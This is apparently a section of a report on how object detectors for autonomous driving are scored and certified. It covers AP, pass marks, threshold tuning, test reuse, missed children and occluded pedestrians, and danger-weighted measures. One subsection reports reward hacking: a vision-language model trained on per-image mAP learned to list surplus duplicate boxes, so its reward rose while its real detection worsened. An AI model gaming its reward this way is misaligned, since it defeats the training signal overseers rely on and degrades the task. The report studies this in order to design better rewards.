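Separate limits for each class double the size of the output files and the scoring time, which is manageable. They also make AP ignore how scores compare between classes. A detector could score every banana above 0.5 and every person below 0.5 without lowering its AP, so whoever installs it has to set a threshold for each class. COCO has only 80 classes, and its limit hardly affects AP. Raising that limit from 100 to 300 changed AP from 37.4% to 37.5%.

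### Training on AP as a reward

These weaknesses matter more when a training program optimises AP directly. In reinforcement learning, the program samples several answers from a model, scores each with a reward, and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. If the reward has a loophole, the model tends to learn to exploit it, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes an image and a text request and writes out boxes as text. The reward was the answer's mAP, computed on each image separately with COCO's official code, which leaves out any class with no object in the images being scored. The request listed the classes present in the image and a few absent ones, so the model could draw boxes for absent classes without lowering its reward. During training, its answers grew much longer as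 it listed more objects, many of them duplicates.

On a set of COCO images where all 80 classes counted, the surplus boxes were no longer free:

| Reward in training | mAP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.2% | 56.1% | 33.8% |
| mAP | 11.8% | 46.0% | 33.3% |
| mAP × length penalty | 21.1% | 67.3% | 43.8% |

(The text of the paper gives 57.6% for the last precision figure, but its tables give 67.3%.) Training on plain mAP made the model worse than no training, and the extra boxes did not even raise recall. This case shows that a detector's reward can keep rising while the detector gets worse at the task, and that a test with different rules can reveal the decline. It is not an example of an inflated benchmark score.

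The length penalty multiplies the reward by min(1, objects / boxes). If an image has four objects, an answer with eight boxes gets half the reward, while an answer with two boxes loses reward only through its lower mAP. Shen and colleagues found that precision improved more than recall at all three model sizes they tried, and they say that the penalty can lower recall slightly by making the model more cautious. Lower recall is a bad result for a pedestrian detector because it means missing more people. The penalty also depends only on the number of boxes, not their location, so an answer that puts three boxes on one pedestrian and none on her two companions gets no length penalty.

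An earlier reward had a different gap because it did not penalise boxes where there was no object, such as a box on an empty stretch of road. Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, trained a detector to maximise recall. The reward was the number of objects found minus 0.3 for each duplicate box. Average recall with up to 100 boxes per image rose from 54.4% to 68.4%. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that a standard score can differ a lot from what matters in use.

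Later rewards try to close the gaps from both sides:

- *DIP-R1* (2025) combines precision and recall, because a reward for precision alone gives the same value to an answer that finds one object and an answer that finds them all.
- *Artemis* (2025) reduces the reward when the number of boxes differs from the number of objects.
- *RT-RMOT* (2026) first rewards finding more objects, so that the model does not settle for a few safe boxes, and then rewards precision, so that it does not stack boxes around a target.

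*Youtu-VL* (2026) still uses plain mAP as the detection reward, with a separate penalty for repeated text. That penalty would catch a model that writes the same box over and over, but probably not one that lists many different objects that aren't in the image.

Surplus boxes also appear without such a reward. *DetPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL, a newer model in the same family, draws many dense, overlapping false boxes in aerial and thermal images. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which a model draws one huge box around a whole crowd of objects. After reinforcement training, such boxes made up only 3.5% of the model's output, so a well-chosen reward can also reduce errors of this kind.

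Models that write boxes as text often give no confidence scores, which makes AP nearly meaningless. *WasteBench* (2026), a waste-detection benchmark, notes that if every box is given a score of 1, AP depends on the order in which the model happened to write them. It reports precision, recall and F1 for these models instead.

### Surplus boxes under fixed pass marks

A pass mark for precision at a fixed score threshold removes most of the incentive to hedge. In the ten-object example, if all ninety extra boxes score above the threshold, recall rises to 0.90, but precision is 0.09 and the detector fails any sensible pass mark. If they all score below the threshold, the evaluators discard them and recall stays at 0.80.

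A detector with precision to spare can still use hedging to buy recall. Suppose a test has 1,000 pedestrians and marks of 0.60 for precision and 0.75 for recall. A detector finds 720 pedestrians and raises 80 false alarms, so its precision is 0.90 and it fails on recall, at 0.72. Its developer then lets through 400 doubtful boxes, of which 40 hit:

precision = 760 / 1,200 = 0.63

recall = 760 / 1,000 = 0.76

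The detector now passes. This is not really cheating, since the car would output the same boxes in service and find 40 more pedestrians, but it would also raise more than five times as many false alarms. If that many false alarms are unacceptable, the precision mark was too low.

Hedging by giving one object two labels is harder to defend. Suppose a detector finds all 100 road users but cannot distinguish pedestrians from cyclists for 20 of them. If it guesses, it labels about 10 of the 20 correctly, so its precision and recall over both classes together are about 0.90. If it outputs both labels for all 20, it has 100 hits and 20 false alarms, which raises recall to 1 and lowers precision to 0.83. The detector is no better at distinguishing the two classes, and the planning software receives two road users instead of one in each of the 20 cases.

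Evaluators can forbid more than one label per box, but this throws away useful information, because a car should brake even if its detector can't tell whether an object is a pedestrian or a cyclist. *Probabilistic Object Detection* offers a better solution, in which each detection includes a probability for every class. The score depends on the probability given to the true class, so a detector can express uncertainty without adding a second box. The score also penalizes every false alarm. When SSD-300's threshold dropped from 0.5 to 0.05, its score fell from 3.9% to 0.6%. The drawback is that detectors must also report how uncertain the position of each box is. Ordinary detectors do not do this, and all of them scored below 12%. An authority that adopted this score would have to work out new pass marks from scratch.

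### Choosing the settings after the results

The value of a fixed pass mark depends on the evaluation settings. The ten-pedestrian detector failed at a confidence threshold of 0.50 but passed at 0.30, and lowering the minimum IoU raised its recall from 0.80 to 0.90. A developer who can try five confidence thresholds, three overlap minimums, two rules for ignored objects and two selections of images has 60 results to choose from.

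Choosing the threshold afterwards is common and often disclosed. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a detector for British mammals, reports its main precision and recall at a threshold of 0.62 and states that this value gave the highest F1 on the same validation images. It also gives results on a separate test set. The best threshold varies widely between detectors. When *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) compared four models that find objects from a text description, the best thresholds ranged from 0.10 for OWLv2 to 0.41 for SAM 3. The wording of the description is another setting to fix for such models, since the same plant could score 0.78 with one wording and 0.15 with another.

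Ignoring objects that a detector often misses can raise its recall with little effect on precision. Suppose a detector finds 870 of 1,000 pedestrians, for a recall of 0.87, but only 20 of the 100 smallest. If the evaluators decide afterwards that those 100 are too small to count, recall rises to 850 / 900 = 0.94. The 20 boxes on small pedestrians do not become false alarms, because the usual rules leave out detections that match ignored objects.

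Selecting images or classes has a similar effect. Shen and colleagues tested on a filtered version of COCO that excluded categories with more than ten labelled boxes, because such models tend to miss many objects in crowded scenes. They disclosed the filter and used it for every model they compared. But a similar filter in a pedestrian test would remove the busiest crossings.

The remedy is to write down every setting before the test. *Zephyron*'s plan for testing a mobile robot requires testers to declare the class, confidence threshold and minimum IoU, and to define what counts as a timely detection, before testing starts. It also adopts COCO's documented rules for ignored objects and crowds.

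However, a setting chosen in advance may suit a detector badly. *WasteBench* scored several detectors at a common threshold of 0.25, and one of them, YOLOE, had high precision but very low recall because most of its scores were below 0.25. So the authority should let each manufacturer declare the threshold it will use in service, and hold the manufacturer to it. The authority should choose the overlap minimum, the ignore rules and the images itself.

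A manufacturer could choose its threshold with a statistical guarantee, but it matters what is guaranteed. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) first sets a threshold to limit how often the detector keeps fewer boxes than there are objects in the image. This error never grows as the threshold drops, which the method requires. But it depends only on the number of boxes, so two boxes on one pedestrian make up for none on another. A detector that hedges would easily meet this first guarantee, and the method's later steps, which include enlarging the boxes, would have to correct for that.

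### Too many attempts

Even with every setting fixed, a manufacturer can pass by trying often enough. Take the earlier test that allows at most one miss among 100 pedestrians. A detector with a true recall of 0.95 passes about 4% of the time. If the manufacturer may try 20 times, with new images each time, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − (1 − 0.037)^20 = 0.53

Even with fresh images, the authority therefore has to count the attempts and make each one harder to pass. To keep the total chance of wrongly accepting a recall of 0.99 below 5% over 20 attempts, it can allow a 0.25% chance on each attempt. The detector then has to find 597 objects without a miss each time, instead of 299.

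Reusing the same images is worse, because the manufacturer learns from each failure. If the authority returns a list of missed pedestrians, the manufacturer can add similar pictures to the training set, and the next score will rise more than recall on the road does. Even the score alone lets the manufacturer keep changes that happened to help on those images. An authority that has to reuse a test set should report only pass or fail.

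Training on the test images is the extreme case, since the detector can then memorise the answers. This can also happen by accident, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and a random split puts almost the same picture in both the training set and the test set. Such overlap may partly explain why accuracy in the drone study of landmines fell so sharply on a completely withheld test set, although the two test sets may also have differed in other ways. Because anyone can download the public benchmarks, an outsider can rarely rule out that a detector was trained on them.

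The best protection is a hidden test set that the authority collects after the manufacturer has handed over the final detector. LVIS already does part of this by keeping the test labels on a server to which researchers submit their boxes. For certification, hidden sets have three costs:

- Labelling is expensive. Twenty attempts with 597 new pedestrians each would take almost 12,000 pedestrians, and more if the authority wants to test night and rain separately.
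- Outsiders cannot check the labels. A manufacturer that fails because of a labelling error has no way to find out. The authority could publish each set once it has retired it, which would at least expose bad labels afterwards.
- New sets differ in difficulty, so the same detector may pass in spring and fail in autumn. The authority can measure this by running one unchanging reference detector on every set, much as the airport tests scanned control bags.

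## Where the counts mislead about safety-critical objects

A detector can reach its pass marks on a large, well-labelled test set, with every setting fixed in advance, and still miss most of the pedestrians. Precision and recall weight every object equally, so the most common objects, which in traffic are usually cars, dominate the totals.

### How totals hide a class

Take a test set with 950 cars and 50 pedestrians:

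| | Objects | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 950 | 912 | 0.96 |
| Pedestrians | 50 | 20 | 0.40 |
| All | 1,000 | 932 | 0.93 |

With a recall pass mark of 0.90, this detector passes, although it misses 30 of the 50 pedestrians. It would pass even if it missed all 50, because it would still find 912 of the 1,000 objects, a recall of 0.91.

Averaging the two recalls instead of pooling the objects gives (0.96 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.68, which fails. But averaging protects less as the number of classes grows. In COCO's mean over 80 classes, each class has a weight of 1/80, so a class that scores zero lowers the mean by at most 1.25 points. If the average precision for people fell from 60% to zero, the mean would drop by 0.75 points.

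COCO's mean leaves out any class with no labelled objects, so a test without wheelchair users gives the same mean whether the detector would find every wheelchair user or none.

### Which pedestrians detectors miss

Recall for pedestrians alone is also a total, and it can hide large differences between groups of people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, labelled the age and gender of pedestrians in four sets of street images and ran eight detectors on them. For skin tone they used existing labels on one of the four sets, which comes from the United States. These are the average shares of people that the detectors missed:

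| Group | People | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19,524 | 23.8% |
| Children | 591 | 43.9% |
| Lighter-skinned | 2,724 | 30.2% |
| Darker-skinned | 789 | 29.7% |

Every detector missed children more often than adults. Cascade R-CNN, one of the best of the eight, missed 5% of adults and 27% of children. At night, the average miss rates rose to 38% for adults and 63% for children.

Children's higher miss rate has little effect on the combined figure. Adults and children together have a miss rate of 24.3%, only about half a point above the rate for adults. If the detectors had missed all 591 children, the combined rate would have been 26.0%.

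Li and colleagues think size may explain the gap, since children have smaller boxes and the pedestrians that detectors missed also tended to have small boxes. They did not compare children and adults of equal height in the image, so this explanation is plausible but untested. Even if it is correct, the gap is just as dangerous, because a car has to stop for a child at the same distance as for an adult. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found higher miss rates for children in all 24 of the best methods on the Caltech benchmark.

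The evidence on skin tone is much weaker. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, which announced an earlier version of Li and colleagues' results, reported that detection was 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians. In the current version, the average difference is 0.44 points and not statistically significant. Three of the eight detectors show significant gaps of 2 to 4 points, but those three missed lighter-skinned people more often.

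However, the night-time percentages are consistent with a group of only 119 darker-skinned people, too few to rule out a gap of several points. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested another detector, DETR, on photographs labelled by skin tone and found that it generally did better on lighter-skinned people. The pattern changed between the full dataset and random subsets, and in dim light DETR did about equally well on both groups. These results suggest that some detectors have a gap in some conditions, and that a test has to measure it for each detector.

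Li and colleagues left out pedestrians who were under 50 pixels tall or more than slightly hidden. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues studied partly hidden people in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025). They ran eight detectors on 34,720 images from 31 European cities, containing 194,909 pedestrians more than 60 pixels tall. The annotations mark 17 points on each body as visible or hidden. At a confidence threshold of 0.25 and a minimum IoU of 0.5, the detectors missed 22.5% of the pedestrians on average.

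Hiding the legs had the largest effect. The miss rate was on average 21.1 points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden than when it was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 4.7 for eyes, ears and nose. These figures do not isolate single joints, since a parked car that hides an ankle usually hides the knees too. They still matter for safety, because people standing behind parked cars may step out in front of a moving one.

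The miss rate also varied with the direction a pedestrian faced. Calculated from the published differences, it was about 25.5% for people seen from the side, 22.5% from the front and 19.2% from behind. A person crossing the road ahead of a car is usually side-on to it. People with straight legs close together, typically standing still, had a miss rate of about 26.6%, against 19.8% for people whose legs were apart or bent.

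All of these gaps kept the same direction when Khoshkdahan and colleagues left out pedestrians under 110 pixels tall, so small size does not explain them. The gaps were much narrower for the best detector, a version of Cascade R-CNN trained on pedestrians, which missed 5.6% of pedestrians overall.

### Separate marks for each class

The obvious remedy is a separate recall pass mark for each class. The detector in the first example would fail a mark of 0.90 for pedestrians. An authority can also set marks for children, for people seen at night and for people whose legs are hidden.

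Each extra group needs its own data, and the groups that matter most are often the rarest. The night-time percentages that Li and colleagues report for children are consistent with a group of 71. Finding all 71 would show, with 95% confidence, only that a detector's recall for children at night is at least 0.96. An authority that wants more assurance would have to stage scenes, probably with dummies.

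An object's class is also a poor proxy for danger, since a person behind a fence and a person stepping into the road both count as pedestrians. If a test contains 100 pedestrians, ten of them may be in the car's path or about to enter it. One detector misses only five people on the far pavement, while another misses only five of those ten. Both have a pedestrian recall of 0.95, but the second finds only half of the people the car could hit. Pass marks for cars have the same fault, because a parked car counts as much as one turning across the lane.

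### Requiring every critical object

An authority can instead label each dangerous object and require the detector to find them all, as Hasan and colleagues propose for their vehicle test. This deals with the fence if the labeller judges the scene correctly. It also matches a common intuition that no number of correctly detected parked cars can make up for one missed child.

The trouble is that the rule's strictness depends almost entirely on the number of critical objects in the test. If each one is an independent trial, a detector with recall r finds all n of them with probability r^n:

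| True recall on critical objects | 5 objects | 100 objects | 1,000 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |

Hasan and colleagues' trial had only five critical objects. On a test that small, a detector that misses one critical object in ten will pass by finding all five more often than not. Finding all five shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true recall is at least 55%. On 1,000 objects, a detector that misses one in a thousand usually fails, and a single wrong label is enough to fail a perfect detector.

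Requiring a detector to find 100% of critical objects can be a looser standard than an ordinary recall mark of 0.90 on a few hundred objects if the test contains only a few critical ones. An authority would do better to state the recall it wants on critical objects, choose a test long enough to demonstrate it, and work out how many misses to allow.

The rule also rewards a low confidence threshold. A developer whose detector gives the last critical object a score of 0.08 can pass by setting the threshold at 0.07. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' tests, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0 cut the miss rate of the general-purpose detector YOLOv12-S from 31.3% to 5.9%. Some of those extra hits were probably luck, since a detector that outputs enough boxes will sometimes place one on a person.

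### What false alarms cost

A low threshold is harmful because it causes false alarms. A car that brakes hard for no reason can be hit from behind, and drivers may learn to ignore the system or switch it off, losing its protection.

Whether a lower threshold saves lives depends on rates that a pass mark doesn't include. Suppose that lowering it cuts critical misses from two to one per 1,000 hours of driving and raises needless emergency stops from 1 to 50. If one in ten critical misses ends with the car hitting a pedestrian, the change prevents 0.1 pedestrian collisions per 1,000 hours. If one in 500 needless stops causes a rear-end crash, the change also adds about 0.1 rear-end crashes. The lower threshold is probably still better, because pedestrian collisions usually cause worse injuries than rear-end crashes. If needless stops rose to 500 instead of 50, the change would add about one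 rear-end crash per 1,000 hours while still preventing only 0.1 pedestrian collisions, and the case for it would be much weaker.

The precision mark that Hasan and colleagues set beside the rule for critical objects limits how far a developer can lower the threshold. But precision, like recall, counts all errors equally, whatever their consequences. A false pedestrian in the car's lane makes the car brake, while one on a distant balcony probably does nothing, yet each counts as one false positive. A limit on false boxes in the car's path per hour of driving would be more closely tied to the harm.

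### Weighting objects by danger

Ceccarelli and Montecchi try to put danger into both scores. Their criticality model gives each object a weight between 0 and 1, based on three quantities:

- x₁, the object's distance from the vehicle now;
- x₂, the closest it will come if both keep their present velocity;
- x₃, the time until that closest point.

Each quantity has a limit Z beyond which it no longer counts, and becomes a score of max(0, 1 − x² / Z²). The three scores combine as

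weight = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃)

so an object gets the full weight if any one of the scores is 1.

Safety-weighted recall sums the objects' weights instead of counting the objects. If a detector finds nine pedestrians with a weight of 0.1 each and misses one with a weight of 1, its ordinary recall is 0.90 but its weighted recall is about 0.9 / 1.9 = 0.47. Reliability-weighted precision similarly gives false alarms more weight the closer they are to the vehicle or its path.

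The weights depend heavily on the three limits. For example, a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and a person is standing behind a fence 18 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side. If instead there were no fence and a child at the same spot were running towards the car's path at 2.2 metres per second, the child would meet the car in 1.8 seconds.

| Limits (distance, closest distance, time) | Person behind the fence | Running child |
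|---|---|---|
| 20 m, 20 m, 8 s | 0.998 | 1 |
| 25 m, 5 m, 2 s | 0.72 | 1 |

Ceccarelli and Montecchi used both sets of limits, among many others. The first gives the two people practically equal weight. The second gives them different weights, but only because the child is already running. A child standing at the kerb, about to run, gets the same weight as the person behind the fence, because the model uses positions and velocities and has no input for fences or intentions.

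The weighted recall can also reach 1 when the detector misses an object. To calculate it, the evaluator adds up the weights that found objects have at their *detected* positions and speeds, and divides by the sum of the true weights of all objects. Suppose three cars each have a true weight of 0.5. The detector finds two of them but places them too close, which raises their weights to 0.75. The score is then (0.75 + 0.75) / 1.5 = 1. Using true weights in both sums would fix this.

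Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on cars in the 150 validation sequences of nuScenes, using 1,500 combinations of limits. Of these, 567 ranked the detectors differently from ordinary average precision when the maximum centre distance for a match was 0.5 metres, and 1,425 did when it was 4 metres.

These counts make the disagreement look larger than it is. At a 1-metre limit, the detector with the highest average precision scored 0.837 and the next one 0.835. One of the weighted scores reversed their order, giving them 0.877 and 0.881. That example comes from the settings with the largest differences in ranking. In all four such examples that Ceccarelli and Montecchi list, the seven detectors that use lidar beat the two that use only cameras under both scores. The weights mostly reordered detectors that were nearly tied. The comparison covered only rankings, so it does not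 show that the detectors favoured by the weights would cause fewer crashes.

### Comparing planned paths

Another approach leaves the weights to the software that plans the car's path. Planning KL-divergence (PKL), which Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed in 2020, runs a planner twice, once on the ground-truth objects and once on the detector's output. Each run gives a probability for every place the car might be over the next few seconds. PKL measures how far the second set of probabilities, q, departs from the first, p:

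PKL = sum of p × ln(p / q)

The score is 0 if the detections lead to the same plan as the ground truth, and it has no upper limit. Missing a parked car on a side street hardly changes the plan, so it adds almost nothing to the score.

The PKL can be the same for an error that could kill someone and one that causes a needless stop. Suppose a simplified planner can either brake or drive on. If a pedestrian is in the road and the detector misses her, the probability of braking might fall from 0.9 to 0.1, which gives a PKL of 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9 = 1.76. If the road is empty and a false alarm raises the probability of braking from 0.1 to 0.9, the PKL is also 1.76.

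Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, compared PKL with the criticality model. They ran one lidar detector on about 1,000 random moments from nuScenes, again for cars only, and scored each moment both ways, combining weighted precision and recall into one number. They then repeated this after deleting up to three correctly detected cars near the vehicle, and after adding up to three false ones. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both methods put the moments in the same order:

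| Detector output | Moments scored | Rank correlation | With at most 4 cars in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 894 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Cars deleted | 739 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| False cars added | 923 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

PKL and the criticality model's score both got worse on average as Rønnestad and colleagues introduced more errors, which is a minimum requirement for a safety measure. But there was only weak agreement between them on which moments were bad. PKL was more sensitive to false alarms, and the criticality model to misses.

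Safety-weighted recall and PKL gave conflicting results in one scene, where the vehicle is turning right at an intersection while two cars pass in front of it. When Rønnestad and colleagues deleted the nearest car from one detector's output, its safety-weighted recall fell from 0.998 to 0.720, but its PKL improved slightly, from 3.67 to 3.31, because the planned path happened to come closer to the right one without the car. In the same scene, one false car in front of the vehicle raised another detector's PKL from 0.7 to 20.7.

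Rønnestad and colleagues conclude that both measures indicate safety and that evaluators should use them together. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because it includes no crashes or near misses that could show which measure is right when they disagree.

In *Better and safer autonomous driving with predicted object relevance*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi later used the criticality weights to decide which detections to pass to the planner. They raised the confidence threshold for boxes with low weights and lowered it for boxes with high weights. With a base threshold of 0.65 and a factor of 1.3, for example, a distant car moving away needs a score above 0.65 × 1.3 = 0.845, while a car on a collision course needs only 0.65 / 1.3 = 0.5. This is a more sensible way to catch dangerous objects than lowering the threshold for everything.

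It lowered the average PKL of all six detectors that Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested. Three improved greatly, from 78 to 40, from 79 to 43 and from 66 to 37, while the best detector improved only from 3.5 to 3.3. These gains are probably optimistic, because Ceccarelli and Montecchi searched for the best settings on the same ten driving scenes they used for scoring. They also acknowledge that PKL cannot separate safe deviations from hazardous ones.

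The same experiment gives a reason to distrust average precision. A detector with a mean average precision of 0.45 had a PKL of 79, and one with 0.32 had a PKL of 4. We cannot tell from these scores alone whether average precision is a bad guide to planning or this planner performs badly with the first detector's particular mistakes.

### Testing the measures on collisions

In *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) tested danger measures on 159 simulated collisions between the vehicle and another road user, a total of 4,995 frames from the DeepAccident dataset. They applied each measure to the true positions and speeds, with no detector involved, and recorded whether it marked the other road user as critical before the crash.

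The best-known measure of criticality is time to collision, the distance between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. But when a car follows another a few metres behind at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite, so the car ahead does not count as critical. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) instead calculates the gaps vehicles need to stop in time, under stated assumptions about reaction and braking. The braking-distance measure marks everything within 1.1 times the vehicle's own stopping distance as critical.

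| Measure | Collisions with at least one critical frame | Share of frames marked critical | Average time from first mark to crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision under 1 s | 97.7% | 17.1% | 1.1 s |
| Time to collision under 4 s | 97.7% | 34.6% | 2.6 s |
| RSS, 1 m side margin | 89.5% | 18.8% | 1.7 s |
| Braking distance | 95.3% | 58.3% | 4.0 s |
| Time to accident under 1.5 s | 100% | 97.6% | 5.7 s |

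(The percentages in the first column fit 86 collisions and are impossible with 159, so the results probably cover fewer crashes than the description does.)

With no side margin, applying RSS from both vehicles' points of view and accepting either verdict raised the share of collisions in which it marked the other road user from 81% to 98%, and the share of frames from 17% to 36%. Combining time to accident with a set of motorway distance rules marked the other road user in every frame.

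That perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that called every object critical would also have scored 100%. All the cases are collisions, and Gamerdinger and colleagues checked only the road user that was about to collide, so marking harmless objects as critical didn't lower any measure's score. Time to accident comes close to being such a rule, because the formula they give for it contains only speeds, not the distance to the other road user. Below a certain speed, it marks every object around the car as critical.

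The low scores are more informative, although the other vehicle may not be dangerous yet six seconds before a crash. In about one collision in ten, RSS never marked the other vehicle. If an authority used RSS to choose which objects count in a recall test, a detector could miss a vehicle the car was about to hit without lowering its recall score.

None of these studies links a detector's danger-weighted score to crashes on real roads. The work by Liao and colleagues described earlier comes closest. Their score tracked collision rates in simulated driving better than mean average precision did.

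### The case for simple counts

Anyone with the boxes and the labels can recount hits and misses and get the same answer. A danger weight also needs every object's velocity, three chosen limits, and the assumption that nobody speeds up, brakes or turns. If the rules left the limits open, a manufacturer could try all 1,500 combinations and report the one that ranked its detector first. PKL needs a planner, and a detector can score badly because the planner is poor. That may be why plain counts predicted driving better than planner-based measures in the study Hoss cites.

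Even counting every object once involves an assumption about danger, because it gives a parked car 50 metres away the same weight as a child in the lane. Few people would defend that assumption if it were written down. The main advantage of counts is that outsiders can check them, and an authority can keep that advantage while counting different things.

One way is to draw a zone and report plain counts inside it. Gamerdinger and colleagues' braking-distance formula gives the length of the zone as

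1.1 × (speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking))

A car travelling at 50 km/h, with a delay of 1 second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, stops in about 30 metres. The authority could require a recall mark for pedestrians within that distance who are in the lane or within a few metres of it, with enough examples to support the mark. It could also count false boxes in the same zone per hour of driving. Opponents could easily dispute any term in this rule, such as whether 6 metres per second squared is realistic on a wet road.

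Rønnestad and colleagues describe a related measure, the greatest distance up to which a detector misses no pedestrian. If that distance is 28 metres and the car needs 33 at a given speed, the detector isn't good enough for that speed. The measure is easy to understand, but like the rule that every critical object be found, it gets stricter as the test grows, because one unlucky miss at 12 metres lowers the result to 12 metres.

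A zone also leaves out some people whom the criticality model would probably rate as dangerous, such as a cyclist 15 metres to the side who is approaching a junction fast. The authority could use the model to find such cases, have people review them, and explicitly add them to the count.
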